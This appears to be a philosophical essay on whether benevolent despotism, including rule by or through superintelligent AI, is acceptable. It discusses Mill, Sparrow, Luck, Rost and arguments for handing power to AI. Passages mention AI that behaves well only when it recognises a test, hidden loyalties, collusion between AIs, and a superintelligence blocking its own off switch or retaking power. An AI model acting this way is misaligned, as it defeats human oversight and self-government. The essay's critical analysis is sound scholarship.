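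Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but showed no significant change after it was removed.

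Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill, so they conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen's result for experienced doctors is consistent with their odds of finding a growth being anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher after AI use. Budzyń estimates that the odds were 31 per cent lower, but a drop of only 11 per cent would also fit his data. The Norwegian doctors also went through the three phases in a fixed order, so they may have gained experience that hid a loss.

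### Help that leaves people something to do

In nearly all the AI studies, people who kept doing the hard part of the work lost little or nothing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised comforting others while an AI judged their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect.

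A good despot could therefore try to act like a tutor who gives hints. He could leave his people to work out a school budget, for example, and comment on their mistakes. But they might not take up the offer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial, in 18 Tennessee schools, of an AI mathematics tutor that coached pupils instead of giving them answers. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the practice sessions that included mistakes. Assignment to the programme raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as the same practice material does without AI.

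Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is making a whole population more or less capable. The randomised trials are small and narrow, and the large records of AI use don't show what people can do without it. The trials are much weaker evidence about life under a despot. Someone who relies on a chatbot can stop using it, but a despot's subject can't take back a decision about war. A pupil who outsources his homework could also fail an exam, while a subject might never have to govern without the despot. And a despot's subjects should be compared with citizens of a democracy, who also leave most public decisions to others.

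The division of Germany offers a comparison on the right scale. Tim Friehe and colleagues reported in 2015 that people from the former East and West differed in several personality traits, including how much control they felt they had over their lives. But East Germany also had a planned economy and a secret police, and its government was far from a good despotism. Millions left before the Berlin Wall went up, and those who stayed may have been less restless to begin with.

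A better experiment would randomly assign housing cooperatives to three groups. In the first, residents would have the final say over repairs, rents and shared spaces. In the second, they would make the same decisions, but a skilled manager could overrule them. In the third, a skilled manager would consult them and then decide alone. After ten years, researchers could give all the residents an unfamiliar problem and compare how well each group handled it and how much residents still cared about their cooperative. They would have to allow for differences in how well the buildings had been run.

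If the first two groups did equally well and the third did worse, a lenient despot could give people the practice they need. If the first group did better than the second, that would support Mill's doubts about such a despot.

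## Benevolent rule with artificial intelligence

A superintelligence might have the all-seeing mind that Mill granted his good despot, and a person who commanded one could use that mind. Mill wrote about human rulers, so we have to work out how AI would affect each of his premises.

### Mill's premises with AI added

Frederick II complained that a king can't be everywhere and that officials send him false reports. An AI could read every new hospital record, court file and school budget in a country the same day, and check them against each other. But it could learn this much only by watching people closely, and people act differently when they know they're being watched. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a man shopping online for an engagement ring who has to hide his browsing from advertising algorithms so that their adverts don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has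 interfered with him, but he acts with the algorithms in mind. An all-seeing ruler could have this effect on everything people do, including criticising the ruler.

Kings also needed their subjects to fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Such a workforce wouldn't strike, desert or neglect a decree, and it could defend a passive nation against invaders, so the national decline that Mill predicted need not happen. But the subjects would lose their bargaining power. Kant expected kings to educate and consult their people because kings needed soldiers and taxes, and a ruler with AI labour would not need his subjects for either. He would also have less reason to exploit them, since they would have little that he wanted, but their welfare would depend almost entirely on his goodwill.

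A lenient despot might allow a free press and then build a reservoir that his people oppose. Mill expected such a despot to lose the conflict eventually. He would lose because he needed people to build the reservoir, guard it and pay for it. If AI replaced these people, he could let the protests go on for fifty years. A tolerant despotism would then be more stable than Mill thought possible, but its people would learn that nothing they said could make the ruler give way. The protests might also fade without censorship, because the despot could use algorithms to shape what people think. Hamilton argues that social media algorithms already do this and give company executives influence over elections.

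To prevent passivity, a good despot could give everyone an AI tutor and plenty of free time. The experiments with AI in education suggest that this could help people who still did the hard thinking themselves, though many of the Tennessee pupils hardly used their tutor. But AI weakens the best reply to Mill, which was that surgeons, shipbuilders and farmers get plenty of practice in thinking even under a despot. They get this practice because their decisions have consequences. If an AI operates better than any surgeon, a despot who reserves operations for human surgeons to keep them in practice will let some patients die whom the AI could have saved.

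This would be a problem under an elected government too. It strengthens Mill's case for public participation in one way, because deciding what a country should aim at may be among the few kinds of work in which people's choices still have consequences. Friendship, art and bringing up children would also remain, and a despot could leave all of these alone.

### Sparrow on friendly masters

In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He draws on Pettit's view that a person is unfree under anyone with an unchecked power to interfere. On this view, people would be unfree even under a superintelligence that cared about their welfare, because, like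 pets, they would have only the freedom it allowed them.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master. It might interfere only for our own good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask us what we want and then carry it out, as a civil service does. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but he says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might explain itself very well, but most people who worry about superintelligence assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case citizens could not stop it.

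The designers might instead guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that such a machine pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks it would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to, and that we would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that a machine incapable of certain desires would count as an agent. Fixing its aims would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

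Engineers can in principle examine the mechanism that produces an AI's choices, so it may be easier to establish for an AI than for a human ruler whether it could never do harm or merely never will. If they proved that nothing could ever lead the AI to take the shopkeeper's shop, she would have a better guarantee than any constitution has given. But engineers who understood the mechanism that well could probably change it, and she would then be in their power instead of the AI's.

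Sparrow adds that people would have a strong incentive to pander to the AI, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and might live in fear that their good fortune would end. That may well describe life under an AI that might turn on people, but nobody would need to please one that everyone knew to be dependable. Sparrow also allows that we might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that this is a threat rather than a promise. So someone who expected an AI to cure every disease could accept that it would be our master and still want it.

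### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God. We can't overthrow God, meet God as an equal, or control what God does to us. If we should want nothing with this kind of power over us to exist, we should want God not to exist, however good God would be. Luck thinks anyone who wants God to exist, believer or not, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

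Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and describes two futures to show why this might be a good thing. In both, AI gives people new technology, luxury slowly corrupts them, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although humanity is less free in it. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, as free as we can be while a good agent is still able to interfere when that is right.

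The story shows that people should sometimes be subject to someone else's control. It shows much less about who should govern them, because Luck's AI needs only the power to prevent an atrocity against others, which a guard could have without setting taxes or running schools.

Luck's comparison with God has a similar weakness. He allows that his God might never intervene. A believer can want such a God to exist without wanting to be governed by God, whereas an AI ruler would govern every day. People would also have to choose to build the AI and then find out whether it was good, while Luck's God is good by definition. Richard Price made the same assumption when he said that perfectly dependable rulers could not possess too much power. Some people also accept the conclusion that Luck expects believers to resist, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that he hopes there is no God.

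Luck also compares the AI to a parent. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he doesn't argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Without that claim, the comparison shows that domination is sometimes justified, but a defender of AI rule must still explain what would justify dominating adults. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

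### Handing power to an AI

Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, thinks that better decisions would justify rule by a benevolent AI. He argues that designers can give an AI more compassion and honesty than evolution gave people, that it will be better at hard questions such as how to divide the resources of space, and that it can decide quickly enough to keep up with technological change. He compares letting humans veto its decisions to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. Unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, citizens often disagree about what their government should try to achieve.

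Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to meet six conditions before they make most high-stakes decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from research into their inner workings.
- **Skill at philosophy:** they look for moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't already hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether they reason better than the best humans.
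- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are far more capable than people.
- **A record:** they have already done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and have advised humans on major decisions for some time.

These conditions are a serious answer to the reliability argument. Plato's guardians also had to pass years of tests, but other guardians ran those tests, whereas here humans would test the AI. The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check, because an AI would sometimes disagree with us whether its moral views were better or worse than ours.

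Bentham's Bulldog also argues that keeping humans in charge could exclude more beings than a handoff would. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and thinks they may be able to suffer and flourish. Liberal principles would support giving them ordinary political rights, and there could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He uses Nick Bostrom's rough estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human to argue that a handoff could benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a say. As a compromise, he suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

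If digital minds have welfare, that is a strong argument for giving them votes. It is a weaker argument for rule by wise AIs, since voters needn't be wise and digital ones might vote for their own interests. Humans would also become a permanent minority, like the Catholics in Arneson's example of Northern Ireland. And if each copy of a program had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could run enough copies to form a majority.

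In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) asks what would be missing if a people voted to put an AI in charge. In his example, an AI called Landru uses surveys and social media to design better policies than politicians do. After a politician ignores its advice with bad results, a referendum lets Landru make all policy. Its laws are the ones people would choose if they were fully informed, but Slater thinks they still lack the people's authorisation. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he wouldn't have wronged her, but she might still feel that the decision wasn't hers. Slater would let an AI draft policies, provided the community understands and approves them.

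Many employers would gladly hand off decisions about furniture permanently, so the example works better for decisions that people have reason to want to make themselves, such as whether to go to war. The employer can also change her mind and take the decisions back. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible too, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. On a 2026 podcast from Forethought, he discussed the alternative of "tying ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

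If people deliberately made a ruling AI irremovable, they would be choosing a despot. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Giving an AI permanent power is harder to defend than such a sale, because it would also bind children who never voted for it.

### One person with an obedient AI

The 2026 forum post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends rule by a person who commands an artificial superintelligence (ASI). It disputes the saying that power corrupts, arguing that rulers became cruel mainly because they had to compete for power, and losing it could mean torture and death. They also wanted other people's land and labour, and flatterers misinformed them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have an honest adviser and no rivals to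 fear. He could also make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing himself. The author thinks most people have more empathy than sadism and would usually become better over decades or centuries of safety, reflection and honest criticism.

The author guesses that one person's control of a superintelligence would have a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a truly horrible outcome. These figures are not based on data, and the author calls the uncertainty large. The author would prefer people not to build a superintelligence until they understand it better, but thinks that one ruler would be less dangerous than widespread access to AIs that can invent new weapons.

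The post grew out of a debate in which an opponent cited Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. He was the same man in both places, but he had far more power over the Congolese. The post's author answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with AI wouldn't need to extract from anyone. The opponent also doubted that rulers would want an honest adviser, since they have always liked yes-men and could now order an AI that agreed with them. A commenter on the post compared its argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried".

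No ruler has been completely secure, so nobody can test the claim directly, but the extortion and neglect that Mill described among India's protected princes count against it. A defender of the claim could reply that the princes still wanted money, but that would explain only the extortion. A ruler with an AI could avoid neglecting people by ordering it once to look after them, but it would do so according to his idea of a good life. If he thought that everyone would be happier in his religion, he could do a great deal of harm while trying to help them.

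A small risk of choosing a bad ruler matters more if the ruler can't be replaced. A cruel king's rule at least ends when he dies. If AI could keep a ruler alive and in power for centuries, people would have only one chance to choose well.

### Machines without a will

The status argument is an objection to being subject to another's unchecked will, so a machine with no will might make people freer. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that it can. Police officers, judges and other officials need discretion to apply the law, which leaves other people at their mercy. An officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" can choose whom to search, but a red-light camera has no such choice. It has no moods, and drivers gain nothing by being deferential to it. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who value non-domination should support automation for the same reason they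 support the rule of law. They add, citing Kolodny, that nobody can be socially inferior to an automated system.

This works only if elected representatives, or people they delegate the job to, introduce the system, if it uses only factors that everyone can accept, and if citizens can contest its decisions. Without these conditions, a bank's loan algorithm just carries out the will of the bankers. Hamilton thinks that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people in this way, because companies design them for their own benefit and users can do little to hold anyone to account. He considers his argument compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, since they also accept that automation can increase domination.

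Sparks and Jayaram think that something may be lost even when automation works well. A prisoner can blame the judge who sentenced him, and the judge can be affected by his resentment. If an automated system sentences him, his resentment can't affect it, and its designers can say that they never foresaw his case. People experience a milder form of this when they argue with a clerk whose rules leave no room for discretion.

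Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, and their argument doesn't extend to a superintelligent ruler. A camera applies a rule that people have made, but an AI that governs a country has to make new rules, so it needs aims. Either those aims are its own and it has something like a will, or another person can set them as he pleases and so rules through it.

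### Which ruler would be worse?

We can now compare a person who rules through an obedient AI with an AI that rules by itself.

| Objection | A person with an obedient AI | An AI that rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | May be cruel, vain or badly advised, and may have a worse successor | May have aims that its designers didn't intend |
| Capacity | Other people get no practice in deciding major questions | Nobody gets this practice |
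| Status | A master for Pettit, and a superior for Kolodny | A master for Pettit, but perhaps not a superior for Kolodny |

Whether a human or an AI would be the more reliable ruler depends on how well people can test AI. We know roughly how human beings vary, but nobody can test a future king in a million simulated crises before he takes power. Engineers could test an AI this way, though it might behave well only because it recognised the test. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. People might think they had handed power to an impartial machine when they had handed it to someone at the company that built it.

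The capacity argument gives little reason to choose between a human ruler and an AI, since a whole people loses the same practice under either. Kolodny's theory of status may favour the AI, while Pettit's counts against both.

### What safeguards could achieve

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a superintelligence with limited authority. It has one defined task, such as monitoring threats to human survival, and elected governments control everything else. People can override or dissolve it, and it needs their renewed approval at regular intervals. Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He concludes that the arrangement still has structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope and resilience. It also has problems with accountability and openness to correction, but technical progress might solve those.

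Rost explains why with a comparison to central banks. Central bankers set interest rates without asking voters, but politicians can read the bank's minutes, question its governor and appoint a new one. If one check is weak, the others may still work, but they all rely on people outside the bank who can tell whether it is doing its job. Rost argues that nobody could judge a superintelligence in this way, so the checks on it would fail together.

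Rost distinguishes two kinds of AI decisions that people can't follow. Some are opaque because people lack the tools to read the AI's reasoning, which research may fix. Others would be beyond human understanding even if people could read all the reasoning. This second problem is harder to solve, because an AI that could reason only in ways people understand would lose much of its usefulness. But people can sometimes judge an AI's results without following its reasoning, as when it predicts which dams will burst. Rost suggests limiting AI whose reasoning is beyond human understanding to areas where people can assess it by its results.

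It may be hard to keep an AI's authority within its original remit. Rost describes three ways it could grow. Legislatures may give the AI more work because it has done well, it may exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards, or its assigned problem may turn out to be connected to others outside its remit. People could have a good reason for approving each extension and still end up with a government they never meant to create.

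Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory and were bound to count against a superintelligence. He replies that the tests give different results for different existing institutions, but an instrumentalist could still reject any test that isn't about outcomes.

Apart from limits on scope, four safeguards are worth comparing:

| Safeguard | Objections it helps to answer | What it leaves unanswered | Is the ruler still a despot? |
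|---|---|---|---|
| A legal power to remove the ruler | Reliability and status | Capacity | No |
| A right to leave | Part of reliability | Capacity and status for those who stay | Yes |
| Local self-government that the ruler can't cancel | Much of capacity | Reliability and status in national affairs | Yes, over national affairs |
| A right to contest decisions before a body that can overrule the ruler | Reliability and part of status | Capacity for the many people who never bring a case | No, if its rulings cover all the ruler's main powers |

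A right to leave used to put pressure on kings, because people who left took their labour and taxes with them. It would put much less pressure on a ruler whose AI did all the work, though it would still let people escape. It would be useless if one ruler controlled the whole planet.

Local self-government gives people the practice that Mill wanted, provided that councils decide things that matter and have to live with their mistakes. If the ruler keeps correcting their decisions, the councils are in the same position as one under Mill's lenient despot. A ruler who couldn't interfere would have to accept that some towns would run their schools badly.

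The capacity argument matters even to someone who cares only about safety, because the power to remove a ruler also depends on people's abilities. If an AI had run the power grid, the courts and the food supply for fifty years, voters might be free to dismiss it but unable to manage without it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand regularly, to keep the skills they need when automatic systems fail. A people could similarly keep in practice by running some important departments itself and accepting worse results.

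These safeguards also have to work in practice. If parliament had a legal right to switch off an AI, the AI would not be a despot in law. But if the AI could easily stop anyone from using the switch, people would keep this right only as long as the AI respected it. They would be legally free, unlike the citizens under Mill's lenient despot, but they would still depend on their ruler's goodwill.

One possible solution is to have several AIs check each other. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could let AIs from different companies act only when they agree, with investigators watching for collusion. Rost thinks any workable scheme would need several AIs. Using several would protect people from the faults of a single AI, but if the AIs could combine against people, those people would be like Simpson's slave with three masters.

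Diderot wanted Catherine II to let her people depose her, and a good AI ruler might want to let its subjects do the same. Catherine could have handed over her army and her treasury, but a superintelligence that did so would still have the intelligence to take them back.

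## Whether welfare without self-government is complete

If people lose nothing by having a good despot, they have little reason to insist on being able to remove him. We can test whether they lose anything by imagining two countries whose people are equally healthy, rich and safe, and report being equally happy. One is a republic, where citizens elect the government, serve on juries and run their own towns. The other is a kingdom under a perfect despot, who decides every public question alone, always for his subjects' welfare, and leaves their work, religion, families and friendships to them.

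Suppose Marta is a dentist in the republic and Lena is a dentist in the kingdom. They have similar patients, marriages and gardens, and in a survey both rate their satisfaction with life at eight out of ten. On Tuesday evenings Marta sits on the committee that runs the harbour. The king's officials run Lena's harbour, so she sings in a choir instead. The nursing-home experiments suggested that control can improve people's health and mood, but the two countries are equal in both. If Lena's life is still going worse than Marta's, the reason must be something other than health or mood.

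### Equal pleasure and the experience machine

For a hedonist, Lena is worse off only if she has less pleasure or more pain. Equal survey answers don't settle this, because people judge their lives by what they are used to, so an eight may stand for less enjoyment in one country than in the other. If the two women's experiences are equally pleasant, a hedonist must conclude that they are equally well off. Lena may even be better off if singing is more enjoyable than harbour business.

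The best-known objection to hedonism is Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and again in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares the two versions. The machine gives you any experiences you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and you don't know you are in it. In the 1974 version you come out every two years, and in the later one you stay for life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. If he is right, one life can be better than another that feels exactly the same.

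Most people share his reluctance, but later experiments cast doubt on the reason for it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused had ignored the rules of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, where real life was much worse than life in the machine, only 3 of 24 chose reality. In another, which stressed only that real life would be unlike the life they knew, 59 per cent still wanted to stay. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to whatever life they already have. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine also meant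 losing everyone they knew, which is a good reason to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that risk aversion may also influence people's answers.

Weijers tried to reduce this attachment by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine for him. In an earlier version, 75 of 124 people (60 per cent) had chosen it. The main difference was that the stranger made real decisions in the earlier machine but only seemed to make them in the later one. If people cared a great deal about making real decisions, we might expect a bigger gap between the two results, though the groups were small enough that chance could have hidden one.

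Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain part of people's reluctance to plug in, but perhaps not all of it, since 45 per cent still chose reality for a stranger who had been happier in the machine. But the experiments show little about despotism, because Lena isn't in a machine. Her patients are real, and her husband really loves her. Someone can refuse to plug in and still think that Lena's life is as good as Marta's. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, points out that we may also refuse because we would give up all control and couldn't change our minds if things went wrong. That is a good reason to fear a real despot, but we have stipulated that nothing will go wrong in Lena's kingdom.

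A closer political parallel to the machine would be a country with sham self-government. The king forges the election results, and his officials secretly arrange for the harbour committee to reach the decisions he wants. A woman there could have exactly the same experiences as Marta, and most of us would think her life was missing something. She resembles Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who dies happy because he never learns that his family and colleagues only pretended to love and respect him. But Lena knows who runs the harbour. We may be objecting to the fraud in the sham country, which we could do even if we saw nothing wrong with open despotism.

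Comparisons between equally pleasant lives also can't show how much people value self-government, because even someone who thinks there is only a tiny chance that it matters has reason to choose the republic. To find out, we'd have to ask people to give something up for it. Suppose people live to 80 in the republic and 82 in the kingdom. Someone who still prefers the republic for its self-government values it at more than two years of life. Marta's neighbours might prefer the republic only because they are used to voting, so we should also ask people who have lived for a long time in both countries.

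### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill was a hedonist who thought that capacities were part of happiness. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if almost everyone who knows both prefers it, even when it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. He thought people who know both kinds prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, he wrote, even if convinced that the fool was better satisfied with life. He allowed that we might attribute this preference to pride or to the love of liberty and independence, but he thought the best name for it was a sense of dignity. He considered that sense an essential part of happiness for people who have it strongly.

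On this view, being happy is different from being content. Someone with few capacities is easy to satisfy, so a person whose capacities have shrunk may rate their life eight out of ten and still have a much poorer life than someone else who gives the same rating. Mill also explained why such a person might not complain. In most people, he thought, the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", which dies if their work and company don't exercise it. They then choose lower pleasures because they can no longer enjoy any others.

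This lets a utilitarian object to a despot who makes his people passive, without appealing to rights. But Lena isn't passive. She diagnoses difficult cases, sings Bach and argues with her husband about novels. To show that she is missing a higher pleasure, Mill would need people who know both lives to prefer governing, and many people who have served on committees would rather sing in a choir. He could reply that the choice is between whole ways of life, not two ways of spending an evening. Someone might skip every meeting and still refuse to live where she could never attend one. But Mill accepted the majority verdict of those who know both. If most people who moved from the republic to the kingdom preferred it there, he would have to conclude that Lena was at least as happy as Marta.

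Scholars also dispute whether Mill remained a hedonist. Critics argue that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then nobility is good in itself and pleasure isn't the only good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a hedonist could claim that nobility makes an experience more pleasant, but questions how it could do so. Sumner suggests that Mill meant the pleasure of writing poetry to include both the writing and the enjoyment of it, so a machine couldn't supply it. On that reading, a despot can't supply the pleasure of self-government either, however cheerful he makes his subjects.

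### Wanting what the ruler allows

A desire theorist will say that Lena is worse off than Marta if she wants a say in public affairs and can't have one. If she doesn't want one, her position is harder to assess, because she may have stopped wanting it when she saw that she couldn't get it. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), uses the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted in this way to what they can get. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Going without the grapes no longer frustrates any desire the fox has, but only because he stopped wanting them when he couldn't have them.

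Elster also argues that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them. A king who aimed only at satisfying desires could therefore change what his subjects wanted instead of his policies, and he would have no reason to prefer either method.

Nussbaum (2012), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, opens with a woman's account of a doctor who was upset by the dirty conditions in the women's quarters of a house and assumed they caused the women constant pain. The woman says he was wrong, because to people who think little of themselves "neglect does not seem unjust". In a 2001 article of the same title, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and proposes a list of central human capabilities instead, including being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life.

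But adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. Nobody pities adults for giving up a childhood wish to fly. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that dropping a hopeless desire can spare a person disappointment and conflict, as the Stoics and Epicureans taught, and that critics confuse this with less healthy changes. Lena might not want a vote for several different reasons:

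- She would once have liked one, but she saw that it wasn't going to happen and has stopped minding.
- She has decided that elections are silly, although she knows nothing about them. This is the fox's mistake.
- She still wants a vote but has come to believe that what she wants doesn't matter. Breakey calls this learned worthlessness.

In the last case she has clearly lost something. In the first she may have done the wisest thing open to her. That doesn't excuse the king, because he makes it impossible for her to vote, whereas our inability to fly is natural. Breakey thinks we can respect an adapted preference as a person's own and still be cautious about relying on it in politics.

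One way to test Lena's preference is to ask whether she would keep it after thinking it over, a test Breakey takes from the philosopher Donald Bruckner. If she spent a year in the republic, sat on a committee there and went home content, it would be hard to dismiss her contentment as resignation. If she came back wanting a vote, she would have a new, unsatisfied desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory should count only desires that people actually have. So a desire theorist may have to say that the visit made her worse off, and that a vote would have done her no good before she wanted it.

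Sumner, by contrast, argued in a 1996 book that welfare is authentic happiness. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that a person's satisfaction is authentic only if it doesn't rest on false beliefs about parts of her life that matter to her or result from indoctrination, coercion or exploitation. Sumner thought we should doubt the reported satisfaction of a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife because such people have never had the chance to form their own values.

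The subjects in Mill's definition of a good despotism fail this test, because their government has formed their minds to accept their position. Lena passes if her school taught her the arguments for self-government fairly and her newspapers report honestly on the republic. Marta's school probably taught her to admire voting, so she has to pass the test too. Petersen notes that Sumner never fully explained what autonomy requires, and without that explanation it is hard to say when teaching becomes indoctrination.

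Petersen also objects to the requirement about false beliefs. A man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. On Sumner's theory, your terror doesn't lower your welfare, because it rested on a mistake. It is hard to believe this, or that the same would be true of a subject who spent his life dreading a king who would never have hurt him.

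Sumner also holds that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience. Together, his requirements support the view that the subjects of a perfect despot may lack nothing. If Lena knows the facts, formed her own values, and never feels the absence of a vote, her welfare is as complete as Marta's.

### Why politics in particular?

An objective list theorist can say Lena is missing something even if she never feels the lack. The obvious candidates are agency, achievement and practical wisdom. But Lena makes dozens of decisions a day, has saved people from years of pain, and judges well what to do about a frightened child or an ailing parent. Nobody has to pursue every worthwhile activity, and we don't usually think a person's life is incomplete because she has never played an instrument.

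A defender of self-government might say that it differs from other activities because public decisions set the terms for private ones. Lena can decide how to run her surgery, but she has no part in deciding who may practise dentistry, what patients pay, or what children learn. If living one's own life is a good, having some control over its terms is plausibly part of that good. Another argument is that settling common affairs with strangers as equals is a good that private success can't replace, just as learning can't replace friendship. Aristotle's claim that human beings are by nature political animals would, if accepted, support this argument.

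Both arguments have trouble with citizens who ignore politics. Suppose Marta's brother never votes or reads the news. If the good consists in taking part, he lacks it as much as Lena does, and the king hasn't deprived her of anything the republic gives him. If it consists in being able to take part, as on Nussbaum's list, he has it and Lena doesn't, but then we need to explain why an ability he never uses makes his life go better. The best answer may be that he is responsible for his inactivity, since he can change his mind, while Lena has no choice about hers. This difference is real but fairly small, and some theorists would deny that it affects his welfare at all. On the hybrid theories that Derek Parfit and others have discussed, a good benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it.

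Even if self-government belongs on the list, a life without it can be better overall than a life with it. Lena could lack that one good and have more of several others. An objective list theorist who thinks Lena's welfare is incomplete may still advise Marta to move to the kingdom for the extra two years of life.

### When nothing needs human effort

Lena's life looks full partly because people need dentists. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left to live for in a "solved world", where people had developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and no practical task needed human effort. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, most earlier utopias still have problems such as illness and scarcity and only handle them better.

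In *Deep Utopia*, as described in Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, and Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by learning to enjoy friendship, art, sport and nature. Deep redundancy also covers the things people do for themselves. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and a machine could put a new language into their brains, so they would no longer need to jog or study Greek, though they still could.

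Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life in these conditions. People could enjoy intense pleasure and great beauty, and AI could set them absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He accepts that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, their lives would lack something, because they would no longer produce anything of value in the world. But he suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against extra pleasure, which we would need to know to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

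Mill had come close to this problem. He predicted that human effort would eventually overcome most poverty and disease, and thought that anyone who joined the struggle would get "a noble enjoyment from the contest itself". He didn't say what people would enjoy once most poverty and disease were gone.

This loss comes from abundance, not despotism. If the republic and the kingdom have the same machines, Marta and Lena will both lose their patients. Someone who blames an AI ruler for leaving people with nothing useful to do should therefore compare its subjects with the citizens of an equally advanced democracy, not with people today.

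But the form of government might matter more in a solved world. Lena now has plenty of decisions to make even without a vote. Once machines do the dentistry, she will have only the choir, while Marta will still have her harbour committee. An AI might run the harbour better than the committee does, so in one sense Marta's work would be redundant. Yet it would differ from a challenge an AI designed to keep her busy, because her decisions would change the harbour, sometimes for the worse. Citizens could keep this kind of work only if they accepted some bad decisions. They would give up less on questions with no single right answer. If a harbour would do equally well for sailing boats or as a bird reserve, nobody loses much by letting the people who live beside it choose.

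### A loss and a wrong

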